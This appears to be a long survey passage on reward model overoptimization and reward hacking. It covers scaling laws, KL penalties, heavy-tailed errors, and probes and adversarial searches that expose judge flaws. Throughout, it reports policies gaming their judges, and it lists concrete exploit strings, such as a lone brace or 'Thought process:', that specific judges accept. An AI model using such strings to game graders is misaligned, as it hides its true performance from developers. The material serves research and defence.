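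Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found that the effect on true quality can depend on the judge. They trained policies to write stories, using judges that compared two stories at a time, and used a 32-billion-parameter judge as the gold standard for quality. When the training judge reasoned before its verdict, the 8-billion-parameter policy's quality peaked around step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter policy's around step 320. Two smaller policies peaked near the end of the run, at about step 460. When the training judge gave only a verdict, the largest policy peaked at step 450.

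The reasoning judges were more accurate on held-out pairs at every size, but policies trained with the verdict-only judges peaked at a higher gold score in seven of eight matched comparisons. On average, those policies then lost 60 rating points by the end of the run, while policies trained with the reasoning judges lost 130. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so the reasoning itself may not be the cause.

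### What a KL penalty changes

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy reward at a given KL divergence, but not a higher gold reward. The penalty made the policy settle at an earlier point on the same curve of gold reward against KL divergence, so stopping an unpenalised run at that divergence would have given the same gold reward.

This result may depend on the training settings, according to the paper. In the discussion under leogao's post *scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, the researchers said they were less confident in it than in their other findings. They guessed that runs with a stronger penalty need many more steps to reach the same divergence, and that something odd happens during the extra steps.

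A KL penalty can still help when nobody knows when to stop training. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that PPO against an ordinary reward model gave a much better final policy with a KL penalty than without. The unpenalised run may have gone past the peak in true quality, so this result doesn't contradict Gao and colleagues. A strong penalty can also stop a policy well before the peak. In one of Raychev and colleagues' experiments, the best gold rating rose from 357 to 1,122 as they weakened the regularisation from 0.1 to 0.002.

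The training algorithm may restrain the policy even without an explicit penalty. PPO limits how far each update moves the policy, which slows its drift from the starting point. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) raised the reward for two formatting features and tracked how much more the policy used them under three penalty weights. The results were consistent with a hidden penalty weight of about 0.0065 on top of the stated one. If that is right, halving the stated weight from 0.005 to 0.0025 would increase the policy's eventual response by only 28%, instead of doubling it. The estimate is rough, ranging from 0.0034 to 0.0186 depending on which checkpoint training started from.

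### How much gain the comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

In their model, each response has an independent, normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation σ. A KL budget of K limits the gain to σ√(2K), which matches the early rise in proportion to d. The data set a separate limit, because M comparisons cover at most 2M responses and provide no information about the rest. The best of 2M random draws exceeds the average by at most about σ√(2 log 2M), so the comparisons can't guide the policy beyond a KL divergence of about log M.

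To test the formula, the researchers had a 70-billion-parameter reward model label up to 300,000 pairs. They trained smaller proxy reward models on the labels and recorded the highest gold reward from best-of-N sampling with up to 8,192 samples. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 99.0% for log M and 57.1% for M, the number of comparisons. The square root's advantage over log M was statistically significant only for the larger proxies. Both versions imply steeply diminishing returns from more comparisons. Going from 600 to 300,000 raises √log M by only 40%.

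Aouad and colleagues did not train any policies, so their results don't show when a flaw would surface during training. Their proof also uses an ideal reward model that gives an average score to every response missing from the comparisons. Such a model has no dormant flaws, and optimising against it for longer would bring no further gain but do no harm. A trained reward model may instead give its highest score to a response missing from the comparisons.

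Collecting new comparisons during training should delay the peak. Gao and colleagues considered k rounds, each with a new reward model and an equal share of the total distance d. If α and β stay the same and distances add up, the final gold reward is

k · (d/k) · (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k).

The extra term is βd log k. In the example above, four rounds would raise the gold reward at d = 4.5 from 0.90 to about 2.1. The formula implies that gains grow without limit as rounds are added, because it wrongly assumes an infinite slope at the start of each round. The true benefit must level off, but Gao and colleagues did not test where.

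### Overoptimization without a reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found much the same rise and fall with DPO and two related methods, which use no separate reward model (*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*). They trained models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts and measured how often GPT-4 preferred the models' summaries to those in the dataset. When the KL constraint was weak, most runs did best within the first quarter of the data. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, deteriorated soonest.

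Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But their best-of-N formula, a quadratic in d, fitted about as well, so the fit doesn't show that the same mechanism produced these results.

The mechanism must differ, because these methods never sample from the policy during training, so the policy can't find a flaw and be rewarded for it. Rafailov and colleagues blame the comparisons, which leave most outputs unconstrained. Suppose a prompt has three possible outputs, annotators split evenly between the first two, and nobody compares the third. If the starting policy gives the first two equal probability, DPO's loss is the same whether the trained policy gives the three outputs probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0%, or 5%, 5% and 90%. In a toy problem small enough to track every possible sequence, all three methods shifted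 substantial probability to sequences absent from the data, so gaps in the comparisons can do harm even without exploration.

### Heavy-tailed errors

In Gao and colleagues' curves, quality falls only after a lot of KL divergence. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that proxy reward can become useless with almost no KL divergence if its errors are heavy-tailed. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a value t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. If the starting policy's proxy rewards are heavy-tailed, then for any target proxy reward and any KL limit above zero, some policy reaches the target within the limit.

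The proof constructs such a policy by raising the combined probability of all outputs that score above t to c/t, for some constant c. These outputs then add at least about c to the average reward. The KL divergence is roughly their new probability times the logarithm of the factor by which it increased. With a heavy tail, that logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence shrinks towards zero as t increases.

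For example, suppose the probability of scoring above t is 1/t³, and c = 10:

| Threshold t | Starting probability | New probability | Gain in average proxy reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 10⁹ | 1% | 15 | 0.15 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 0.01% | 15 | 0.0024 |
| 10 million | 1 in 10²¹ | 0.0001% | 15 | 0.00003 |

In the last row, the policy behaves differently in only one output in a million, so its true quality hardly changes while its proxy reward rises by 15. If the probability of scoring above t were e^(−t) instead, a gain of about 10 would require a KL divergence of nearly 10, however high the threshold.

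The formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty also fails when the reward is heavy-tailed. It divides by the average of exp(reward / penalty weight), which is infinite for such a reward at any penalty weight, so no optimum exists. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that limiting Rényi divergence instead of KL divergence rules out unbounded gains for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards. Bounding the reward also prevents this failure, so a judge that can only accept or reject can't produce it. Such a judge can still have dormant flaws, such as accepting a lone brace.

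The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training would find them. A policy trained by sampling has essentially no chance of producing an output with a starting probability of 1 in 10¹⁵ unless reinforcing related outputs first makes it more likely. Kwa and colleagues themselves think it is more likely that both reward and KL divergence would grow.

They also looked for heavy tails in two public reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts generated by a Llama chat model were roughly normal, and so were the Pythia model's scores for random strings of tokens. It was unclear whether Starling's scores for random strings were heavy-tailed. Because sampling can miss rarer outputs, they also searched directly for high-scoring strings. Producing the best one 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the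 average reward by only about 0.02. This is strong evidence that a policy couldn't use that string to gain unlimited reward at low KL divergence, but the search covered only a tiny part of the possible outputs.

Light-tailed reward errors are not enough to prevent overoptimization. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty makes the optimal policy's true quality grow without limit. Gao and colleagues' policies got worse, so at least one of these conditions probably failed, and Kwa and colleagues suspect it was independence.

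In one example, true quality is normally distributed with standard deviation 1. The reward model is exact for very good and very bad outputs, but for outputs within 1 point of average it adds a random error with standard deviation 2. The error averages zero at every level of quality, but nearly all the highest scores go to near-average outputs with large positive errors. Selecting more and more strongly for high scores therefore eventually brings average true quality back to where it started.

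### What a smooth average hides

Gao and colleagues' paper includes one question that shows how little an individual prompt need resemble the average curve. The question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?", and these are some of the answers that best-of-N sampling chose:

| Samples (N) | Chosen answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something used for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
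| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The right answer appears at 10 samples but later loses to the tornado answer. The gold score changes abruptly whenever a new answer wins, and it ends higher than it was for the sponge answer. It rises and falls smoothly only when averaged over many questions.

The same can happen over time in reinforcement learning. Suppose a policy handles 100 types of task, each with its own reward model flaw, and each flaw ruins its task type within 20 steps of onset. If the onsets are spread evenly over 500 steps, average quality falls by a steady 0.2 percentage points per step. The plot looks like gradual decay, although only about four task types are collapsing at any moment. If instead a single flaw affects every task, the average shows no damage until onset and then collapses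 within 20 steps, so a curve fitted to the earlier steps would not predict the collapse.

An average can also improve while a failure becomes more common, as when the robot opened both the right drawer and the wrong one more often. The gold measure may also miss changes in the policy's output. In one of Raychev and colleagues' settings, 94% of the stories the policy wrote when its gold score peaked began with the same line. When the researchers had a different judge compare the best stories from policies trained with verdict-only and reasoning judges, it preferred the verdict-only stories in only 42 of 80 cases, so the advantage they had measured may partly reflect the gold judge's preferences.

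Gao and colleagues caution against extrapolating their curves to policies that can deliberately manipulate a reward model, because they thought such policies could cause abrupt changes. Policies without that ability can also change abruptly, as when symbols and gibberish suddenly spread in Huang and colleagues' run.

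## Which inexpensive checks find flaws before training?

Developers can look for reward model flaws without training anything by scoring a chosen set of outputs and looking for scores that are too high. This takes little compute. Huang and colleagues tested each judge on 6,123 worthless answers, fewer than the 8,192 outputs their policy generated in a single training step. One of their training runs took about three days on 32 GPUs. But the flaws a check can expose depend on where its outputs come from.

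### Fixed probe strings

The simplest check is to give a judge a fixed list of worthless answers and count how many it accepts. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, got their list from a failed training run. They were training a 7-billion-parameter policy, with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, when the policy's outputs shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. When the trained policy answered 5,000 separate questions, 94% of its responses were just "Thought Process:", and the judge accepted about 90% of all the responses.

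The researchers then tried ten strings on many judges: a blank space, three punctuation marks and six openers such as "Solution". They used five sets of questions, from school arithmetic to olympiad mathematics. The table compares the results with each judge's Cohen's kappa on ordinary answers. Kappa measures agreement with human graders, corrected for chance, and equals 1 when agreement is perfect.

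| Judge | Agreement with humans | Average false-positive rate | Worst rate, one string on one question set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.81 | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.88 | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| General-Verifier | 0.70 | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| Multi-sub RM | 0.91 | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.90 | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Testing one string on one set of questions would have been misleading. General-Verifier accepted "Thought process:" on 87% of the olympiad problems but accepted a full stop on almost none of them. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a blank space on 58% of the high-school problems in MATH but on almost none of the general-knowledge questions.

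The judge's prompt matters just as much. When the researchers removed the question, leaving only the response and the reference answer, Qwen2.5-72B's average rate on school arithmetic fell from 88% to zero. They suspect that large judges sometimes solve the problem themselves and compare the reference with their own answer instead of the policy's. Asking Qwen2.5-7B to reason first and taking the majority of five verdicts raised its rate on the same problems from 13% to 88%. A probe therefore needs the exact prompt and settings the judge will have in training.

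Zhao and colleagues also looked for new strings automatically, using a text-embedding model to search 1.5 million short texts for those closest in meaning to three known strings. GPT-4o accepted one of the results, "Let's do this step by step.", on half of the arithmetic problems. This kind of search finds exploits similar to known ones but is unlikely to find very different ones.

The last three judges in the table were fine-tuned for grading. Multi-sub RM and Master-RM-7B both started from Qwen2.5-7B and trained on the same 160,000 examples. Master-RM-7B was also trained on 20,000 opening sentences from solutions, all labelled as wrong answers and none matching the ten test strings. The shared examples cut the average rate from 12.6% to 1.1%, and the added sentences brought it close to zero.

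### A judge that failed the probes but survived training

Huang and colleagues tested several judges, first on static tests and then during reinforcement learning. They began with rule-based checks for mathematics, which almost never accepted a wrong answer but rejected about 14% of correct ones, often because the format was unfamiliar. To recover those answers, they used a hybrid verifier, in which a judge reviews only the answers that the rules reject.

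One judge was the released version of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. The researchers fine-tuned a second version on about 20,000 of the model's own verdicts that matched GPT-4o's. They measured precision (the share of accepted answers that were correct) and recall (the share of correct answers accepted) on answers the rules had rejected. They also tested every judge with 13 patterns of worthless answers.

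| Judge behind the rules | Precision | Recall | Accepted, all 13 patterns | Accepted, gibberish | Exploitation in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 1.5B, as released | 0.68 | 0.49 | 12.3% | 20.8% | None seen |
| DeepSeek 1.5B, fine-tuned | 0.73 | 0.62 | 18.8% | 10.6% | From about step 450 |
| General-Verifier | 0.90 | 0.86 | 7.7% | 18.1% | None seen |
| xVerify-3B | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.4% | 0.0% | None seen |

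The released judge accepted gibberish twice as often as the fine-tuned judge, but the policy learned to write gibberish only when trained against the fine-tuned one. With the released judge, the policy's average score on six mathematics benchmarks peaked at 57.3, compared with 55.0 for rules alone. With the fine-tuned judge, it peaked at 55.6 and later collapsed. The fine-tuned judge also failed on two other training sets, from about step 400 on one and step 200 on the other. The second set covered general science, and training on it left the policy slightly worse on a science benchmark than before.

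The researchers suggest that their policy was not strong enough to exploit the released judge. Chance may also have played a part, because a policy exploited this judge in one of three runs when Lyu and colleagues planted the patterns. The two judges also had different prompts. Only the fine-tuned judge's prompt included the question, and only the released judge was instructed to reject nonsense such as random strings. Removing the question helped substantially in Zhao and colleagues' tests, so fine-tuning may not fully explain the difference between the judges.

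A failed probe proves that a flaw exists, but predicting whether a policy will exploit it also requires knowing how likely the policy is to produce the string that triggers it. A passed probe is evidence only about the strings on the list. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a 2026 judge that Lyu and colleagues tested, accepts a lone "{" on 84.7% of problems, "Thought process:" on 3.2% and almost nothing else on the list. If the list had left out the brace, this judge would have looked nearly sound.

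xVerify-3B, which gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning, did well on both tests. Over 550 training steps, its reward never exceeded GPT-4o's assessment by more than 0.004. Huang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning gives a worthless answer more opportunity to steer the judge. The training evidence for xVerify-3B is a single run.

### Rewriting ordinary responses

Another approach changes features of ordinary responses that should not affect which one is better. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 such changes, including paraphrases, typing errors and extra quotation marks, to response pairs from RewardBench and measured how far the accuracy of ten leading reward models fell. Among the seven models that output a score directly, the one that was most accurate on the original pairs lost first place under 18 of the 28 changes.

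In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, every correct solution puts its final answer in a box, and every wrong one puts it under an "Answer" heading. Swapping the two formats lowered reward models' accuracy from above 95% to as low as 73%. Some of their apparent skill at mathematics was therefore a preference for boxed answers, which a policy could exploit by boxing a wrong answer.

Wu and colleagues reduced this sensitivity by training a reward model to score a response y and its paraphrase ỹ alike. With s as the target score, the loss for each example was

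( r(x, y) − s )² + α · ( r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ) )².

With α = 10, the average accuracy loss fell from 15.3 to 7.9 percentage points on chat and from 20.7 to 15.8 on reasoning, even though the only rewrites used in training were paraphrases. But accuracy on the original pairs fell slightly. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) later used the benchmark to compare other ways of training reward models.

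Pairwise accuracy misses errors that change both responses' scores equally. Most of the test's changes apply to both responses in a pair, so if a reward model gives every response 2 extra points for quotation marks, the ranking stays the same, but a policy would still learn to add them. Comparing each response's score before and after the change would catch this, and Wu and colleagues found large shifts in score where accuracy barely moved. Both measures cover only responses fairly close to the originals. For example, paraphrasing a worked solution would never produce a response that is just a single brace.

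### Scoring every possible token

When outputs are very short, a check can cover every possible one. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten public reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word, word fragment or symbol that the model handles as one unit. Models built on Llama 3 have about 128,000 tokens, and those built on Gemma 2 have about 256,000.

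The scan revealed preferences that researchers would be unlikely to test for. One model gave a very high score to "sonder", a word coined in 2012 for the realisation that strangers have lives as vivid as one's own. Another, from the same developer, gave "freedom" its highest score and "homosexuals" one of its lowest, alongside fragments of computer code. Eight of the ten models tended to give more common words higher scores, and in five of them this held after the researchers controlled for how positive the words were.

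They also asked for the worst thing ever. Most words that scored well on one question scored badly on the other, but a few, including "sonder", "depends" and "impossible", scored well on both. Such words are worth checking because a policy could use an answer that scores well whatever the question. Someone still has to decide whether the score is wrong, which is easier with a mathematics judge because any accepted token that does not match the reference is an error. A scan of that kind would include the lone brace.

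The method scales poorly. With a Llama 3 vocabulary, scoring every two-token answer to one prompt would take about 16 billion scores, and each new prompt needs its own scan.

### Generating tests automatically

Software developers often test a program by feeding it large numbers of machine-generated inputs, a technique called fuzzing. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applied fuzzing to hand-written verifiers for mathematics, structured commands and computer code. A generator produced responses with known faults, such as two contradictory final answers. A permissive verifier and a strict one checked each response, and those that only the permissive verifier accepted were candidate exploits.

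Ray had planted bugs in the permissive verifiers, which accepted 83% of wrong mathematics answers, 87% of wrong commands and 56% of wrong programs. The strict versions accepted none. The generator targeted the planted bugs, so these figures show that the procedure works but don't measure how common such bugs are. A search that tried answers from a fixed pool, with only the reward as feedback, found a mathematics exploit within two tries in 94 of 100 trials. The pool was full of exploits, so a language model could take far longer.

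Tests on existing software are more informative. The open-source checker math-verify accepted 10 of 60 answers that Ray counted as wrong. All ten contained the right number in the text but did not mark a final answer, so accepting them is an error only if the developer requires one to be marked. The tool jsonschema accepted none of 80 faulty commands, but only because it could not parse any of them. The number of wrongly accepted answers therefore needs to be reported with the number the verifier could read.

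The same comparison could work for learned judges, with a stronger judge or a mathematical rule as the strict verifier. It would miss bad answers that both the learned judge and the verifier accept.

### Distances between reward functions

A different line of work compares two reward functions as wholes. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced EPIC, a distance that requires no policy training. It first removes differences that cannot change which policy is best. *Pareto Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Diverse Expert Policy Generation* (2024) writes out the adjusted reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′:

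C(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + E[ γ r(s′, A, S′) − r(s, A, S′) − γ r(S, A, S′) ].

γ is the discount on future reward, and the capital letters are random draws from distributions that the tester chooses. When a policy gives one answer to each prompt, the adjustment amounts to subtracting each prompt's average reward, apart from a constant. With ρ as the correlation between the two adjusted rewards, the distance is

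√( (1 − ρ) / 2 ),

which runs from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for opposite ones. In the paper's experiments, a learned reward's distance from the true reward predicted how well policies trained on it would do.

The result depends heavily on the chosen distribution. Suppose half the outputs for a prompt are right, with a gold reward of 1, and half are wrong, with a gold reward of 0. A reward model gives the same rewards, except that it gives 2 to one kind of wrong output. If that kind makes up 1 in 10,000 of the sampled outputs, ρ is 0.9992 and the distance is 0.02. If it makes up 10%, ρ is 0.47 and the distance is 0.52. In both cases, a policy that maximises the reward model's reward would give only the overrated kind of output.

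Later distances address other weaknesses. *STARC* (2023) bounds worst-case regret from both above and below, so a large distance implies that worst-case regret is large too. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) uses knowledge of how the environment behaves to avoid scoring a learned reward far outside its training data. This is reasonable for predicting ordinary performance, but it could exclude the unusual outputs where dormant flaws lie.

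Auditing a reward model with any of these distances requires a trusted reward for comparison. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) could use EPIC because its simulated tasks had a known goal. Developers have no such reference for open-ended writing.

### Best-of-N as a rehearsal

Best-of-N sampling comes closer to training because the outputs come from the policy itself. Developers draw N outputs for a prompt, sort them by reward model score and read the top ones. An output that the reward model overrates enough to outscore the rest will appear first.

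The formula given earlier for the KL divergence of best-of-N follows from a short calculation. Let u be the share of the policy's outputs that score below a given output. Picking the best of N multiplies the probability density at u by N·u^(N−1). Averaging the logarithm of that factor over the chosen outputs, and assuming no ties, gives

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N.

At N = 10,000 this is about 8.2 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. An output with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being sampled appears in 63% of such batches. If it has the same probability on five different prompts, the chance of seeing it at least once rises above 99%.

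Sorting outputs by reward does not help when the judge only accepts or rejects. If the policy solves a problem 17% of the time, about 1,700 of 10,000 outputs earn full reward, and a lone brace that the judge accepted would tie with the correct answers. Developers would need a second check, such as a mathematical rule, to find it.

Training explores much further than best-of-N sampling. By step 450, Huang and colleagues' policy had written about 3.7 million outputs. An output whose probability stayed at 1 in a million would have a 97% chance of appearing by then, compared with 1% in a batch of 10,000. Best-of-N also multiplies an output's probability by at most N, whereas training can keep reinforcing an output until the policy produces nothing else. If that output started at 1 in a billion, the policy's KL divergence from its starting point would be about 21 nats. Best-of-N would need about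 2.7 billion samples per prompt to match that.

Best-of-N also draws every sample from the starting policy, so it would miss exploits that build up in stages, like those against the Gaia2 judge.

### Borrowing responses from other policies

Outputs from other models can fill some of these gaps. Huang and colleagues found that rule-based checks rejected more correct answers when the answers came from stronger models. Testing only a weak model's answers would have led them to underestimate the problem. Outputs from failed runs are also useful, because the strings from Zhao and colleagues' collapsed policy fooled judges from several other developers.

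Responses borrowed from another model are still a poor guide to what a particular policy will reach. Huang and colleagues measured their judges' precision and recall on answers from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. Such a model is unlikely to answer with a single symbol, but their 7-billion-parameter policy later did so. Conversely, a stronger model may exploit a judge with an elaborate false proof that a smaller policy could never write.

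Developers can calculate a borrowed response's probability under their own starting policy to help judge whether that policy would produce the exploit. This takes one pass through the model and no sampling, but it covers only the exact wording, so it understates how often the policy might produce some version of the exploit.

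## Can adversarial search find the flaws first, and does retraining on them help?

The quick checks score outputs that someone has listed or that a model already produces. Adversarial search uses the reward model's scores to look for new outputs that the reward model overrates. Developers can then add those outputs to its training data before the real policy training run.

Searching only for high scores would also turn up many good answers. An adversarial search therefore needs a second signal to identify bad outputs, preferably one that doesn't require a person to read every candidate. The source of this signal largely determines which flaws each method misses.

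### Looking for disagreement between two reward models

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, get the signal from a second reward model. Their method, Adv-RM, uses reinforcement learning to train an attack policy, a language model whose job is to write responses that the target reward model R₁ scores high and the second model R₂ scores low. The attack policy's reward for response y to prompt x is

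R₁(x, y) − λ · R₂(x, y), if R₁(x, y) > T(x),

and R₁(x, y) minus a large constant otherwise. T(x) is the average score that R₁ gives the starting policy's responses to the same prompt. The researchers rescaled both reward models to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and tried values of 8, 10 and 12 for λ.

The large λ stops the attack policy from settling on responses that both models score highly. With λ = 1, a response that scores 6 with the target and 3 with the second model would get a reward of 3, while one that scores 1 and −1 would get 2. With λ = 10, their rewards are −24 and 11. The threshold T(x) rules out text that both models score poorly. Without it, a response that scores −1 and −3 would get a reward of 29.

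A filter then keeps only responses that score above T(x) and whose R₁ − λR₂ is more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for the starting policy's responses. The researchers had found that small disagreements predicted gold reward poorly. Disagreement had almost no correlation with gold reward on the starting policy's responses (−0.05), but a strong negative correlation on the attack policy's responses (−0.70).

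The researchers used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and attacked a target, an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on its labels. Under their strict criterion, an attack succeeds if the target scores the response above the starting policy's average and the gold score is more than 1.96 standard deviations below average. Adv-RM made four attempts at each of the 128 test prompts, and the response with the largest disagreement met the criterion every time. The researchers also trained an ordinary policy against the target for three times the number of steps that gave the best results. Its responses met the criterion on only 1.3% of prompts, and many were still good apart from quirks such as excessive formatting.

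Both parts of the attack reward were necessary. On the training prompts, strict success was 93% with the full method, 16% with equal weights on the two reward models, and 0% without the threshold.

The researchers also attacked three reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench. Here, four people compared responses without knowing which method had produced them, judging 50 samples per method:

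| Target reward model | A type of response it overrated | Adv-RM success | Success of ordinary overoptimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Repeats the prompt | 100% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | Has gibberish in the middle of a long text | 83% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | Has no punctuation | 79% | 18% |

Attacks on one reward model rarely worked on another. A 405-billion-parameter Llama judge rated only 24% of the attacks on the Llama-Nemotron model as successful, probably because the same responses fooled the judge too. Developers who relied on such a judge for confirmation would have dismissed most of the flaws that these attacks exposed.

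### Steering a model token by token

*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) presents REFORM, a method that starts from a policy whose responses are already known to be good or bad and does not use a second reward model. Pathmanathan and Huang first described REFORM in *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves* (2025).

To find overrated responses, they train a policy on comparisons with the labels reversed, so that it tends to write harmful answers. At each step they take this policy's five most likely next tokens and choose the one with the highest value of

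r(x, text so far plus the token) + α · log π⁻(token),

where π⁻ is the reversed policy and α controls how strongly the search favours fluent text. To find underrated responses, they start from a well-behaved policy and choose tokens that lower the score. The search needs no reinforcement learning, but it takes a shortcut by scoring unfinished text with a model built to score whole responses.

REFORM's advantage was clearest for good responses that the reward model scored too low. For overrated bad responses, which are the ones a policy can exploit, it did about as well as random edits or prompts based on a list of suspected biases. When REFORM considered ten tokens at each step instead of five, it found more overrated responses, but they were less readable.

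Adversarial search doesn't require anyone to guess the weakness in advance. Pathmanathan and Huang report that the search exploited a weakness with mixed languages in Qwen models that it did not find in Mistral models. A list of suspected biases might easily have left this out.

### Gibberish that outscores good answers

Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, make sure the responses are bad by scrambling them. In their method, TOMPA, an attack policy writes ordinary text, a fixed rule replaces each token with another, and the reward model scores the scrambled text. GRPO then updates the attack policy using that score, with no KL penalty. The attack needs only the scores, not the reward model's weights.

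One rule shuffles the whole vocabulary at random, apart from special tokens. The other takes the token numbers written by a Qwen model and reads them with a Llama tokenizer, which assigns the same numbers to different pieces of text. The main target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on RewardBench 2. The researchers tested each attack on 100 prompts, with eight responses per prompt:

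| Text scored | Average score | Share scoring above GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | +17.5 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.4 | 0% |
| Shuffled vocabulary, before training | −18.2 | 1.1% |
| Shuffled vocabulary, after training | +43.8 | 100% |
| Token numbers read by another tokenizer, after training | +33.6 | 97.6% |

Given a prompt for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, one attack produced repeated programming terms mixed with fragments of several languages. This text scored 43.75, while GPT-5's story scored 30.63. Both attacks also worked on a Qwen reward model, where more than 92% of the responses scored higher than GPT-5's.

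The random tokens are as unlike the reward model's training data as the attack's gibberish is, yet they score badly. This suggests that the reward model gives most gibberish a low score and a small fraction an extremely high one, rather than overrating everything unlike its training data. Optimization can find the high-scoring fraction because it searches for the highest score, while random sampling only measures the typical one. With a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, there are around 10^10,460 sequences of 2,048 tokens, so the high-scoring ones can be numerous and still too rare to appear in a random sample, and a developer who tested this reward model on random gibberish would have concluded that it handled gibberish well.

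### Does retraining on the examples help?

Bukharin and colleagues turned their attacks into training data without having anyone label them. In each new pair, the preferred response is one from the starting policy that scored above average, and the rejected response is the attack. They added about 1,000 pairs to the original comparisons, trained a new reward model from scratch, attacked it, and repeated. They stopped after two rounds because the attack no longer worked.

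They then trained ordinary policies against the repaired reward model. With real preference data, the policy stayed better than its starting version for two to three times as many steps as with a conventional reward model. In the experiment with a gold reward model, gold reward peaked only slightly higher, but the policy lost much less of its gain afterwards. A developer who could measure gold reward would get nearly the same result by stopping a conventional run at its peak, so retraining is most useful to developers who can't tell when to stop.

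The procedure took 672 GPU hours, compared with 224 for a conventional run, because each round trains another attack policy and another reward model. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the final policy worse. The researchers suspect the attacks were too alike, so the reward model overfitted to them. RewardBench accuracy rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%, so the benchmark would have shown little of the improvement.

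Pathmanathan and Huang searched for variants of the 5% of training pairs that their reward model ranked most confidently, because earlier work suggested that such pairs influence training most. They added the variants that reversed the model's ranking, which enlarged the training set by about 10%. Retraining improved robustness by an average of 35–45%, while accuracy on unaltered pairs fell by 0.6 percentage points on one dataset and 1.7 on the other. They had to retrain from scratch, because when they continued training the existing model on the new pairs, its accuracy on the second dataset fell from 68.75% to 51.5%, barely better than guessing.

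This robustness result is weaker evidence about reward hacking than it seems. The test pads, capitalises, repeats or misspells parts of the preferred response and counts how often its score drops below that of the rejected one. It therefore measures whether the reward model underrates good responses, not whether it overrates bad ones. Policies trained with PPO against the repaired reward model wrote somewhat less harmful answers, but the researchers stopped those runs early, before a rare flaw had much chance to emerge.

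Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, tested whether training against some attacks protects against others. They studied reward models alongside two kinds of search-engine model, since all three score texts and fail when a worse text outscores a better one. For each response y and an altered copy ỹ, they added to the training loss

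w · max(0, r(x, ỹ) − r(x, y))²,

which penalises the reward model only when the alteration raises the score. The alterations were small edits to characters and words, token swaps chosen by following the reward model's gradients, and unrelated sentences inserted into the text. The combined method also trained on small changes to the tokens' internal representations.

They then attacked a 3-billion-parameter reward model by editing rejected responses until they outscored the preferred one, for up to 512 steps. For inserted sentences, success meant any rise in the preferred response's score. The average number of steps counts a failed attack as 512:

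| Attack | Used in training | Success before | Success after | Average steps before | Average steps after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character and word edits | Yes | 93% | 63% | 98 | 276 |
| Gradient-guided token swaps | Yes | 95% | 65% | 94 | 272 |
| Swaps suggested by a language model | No | 99% | 97% | 49 | 83 |
| Inserted sentences | Yes | 2.3% | 0.03% | – | – |

The attack left out of training still succeeded 97% of the time, though it needed more steps. In the search-engine models, training against insertions gave little protection against edits, and vice versa. Protection carried over better in reward models, where training on inserted sentences alone cut the success rate of character and word edits from 93% to 85%.

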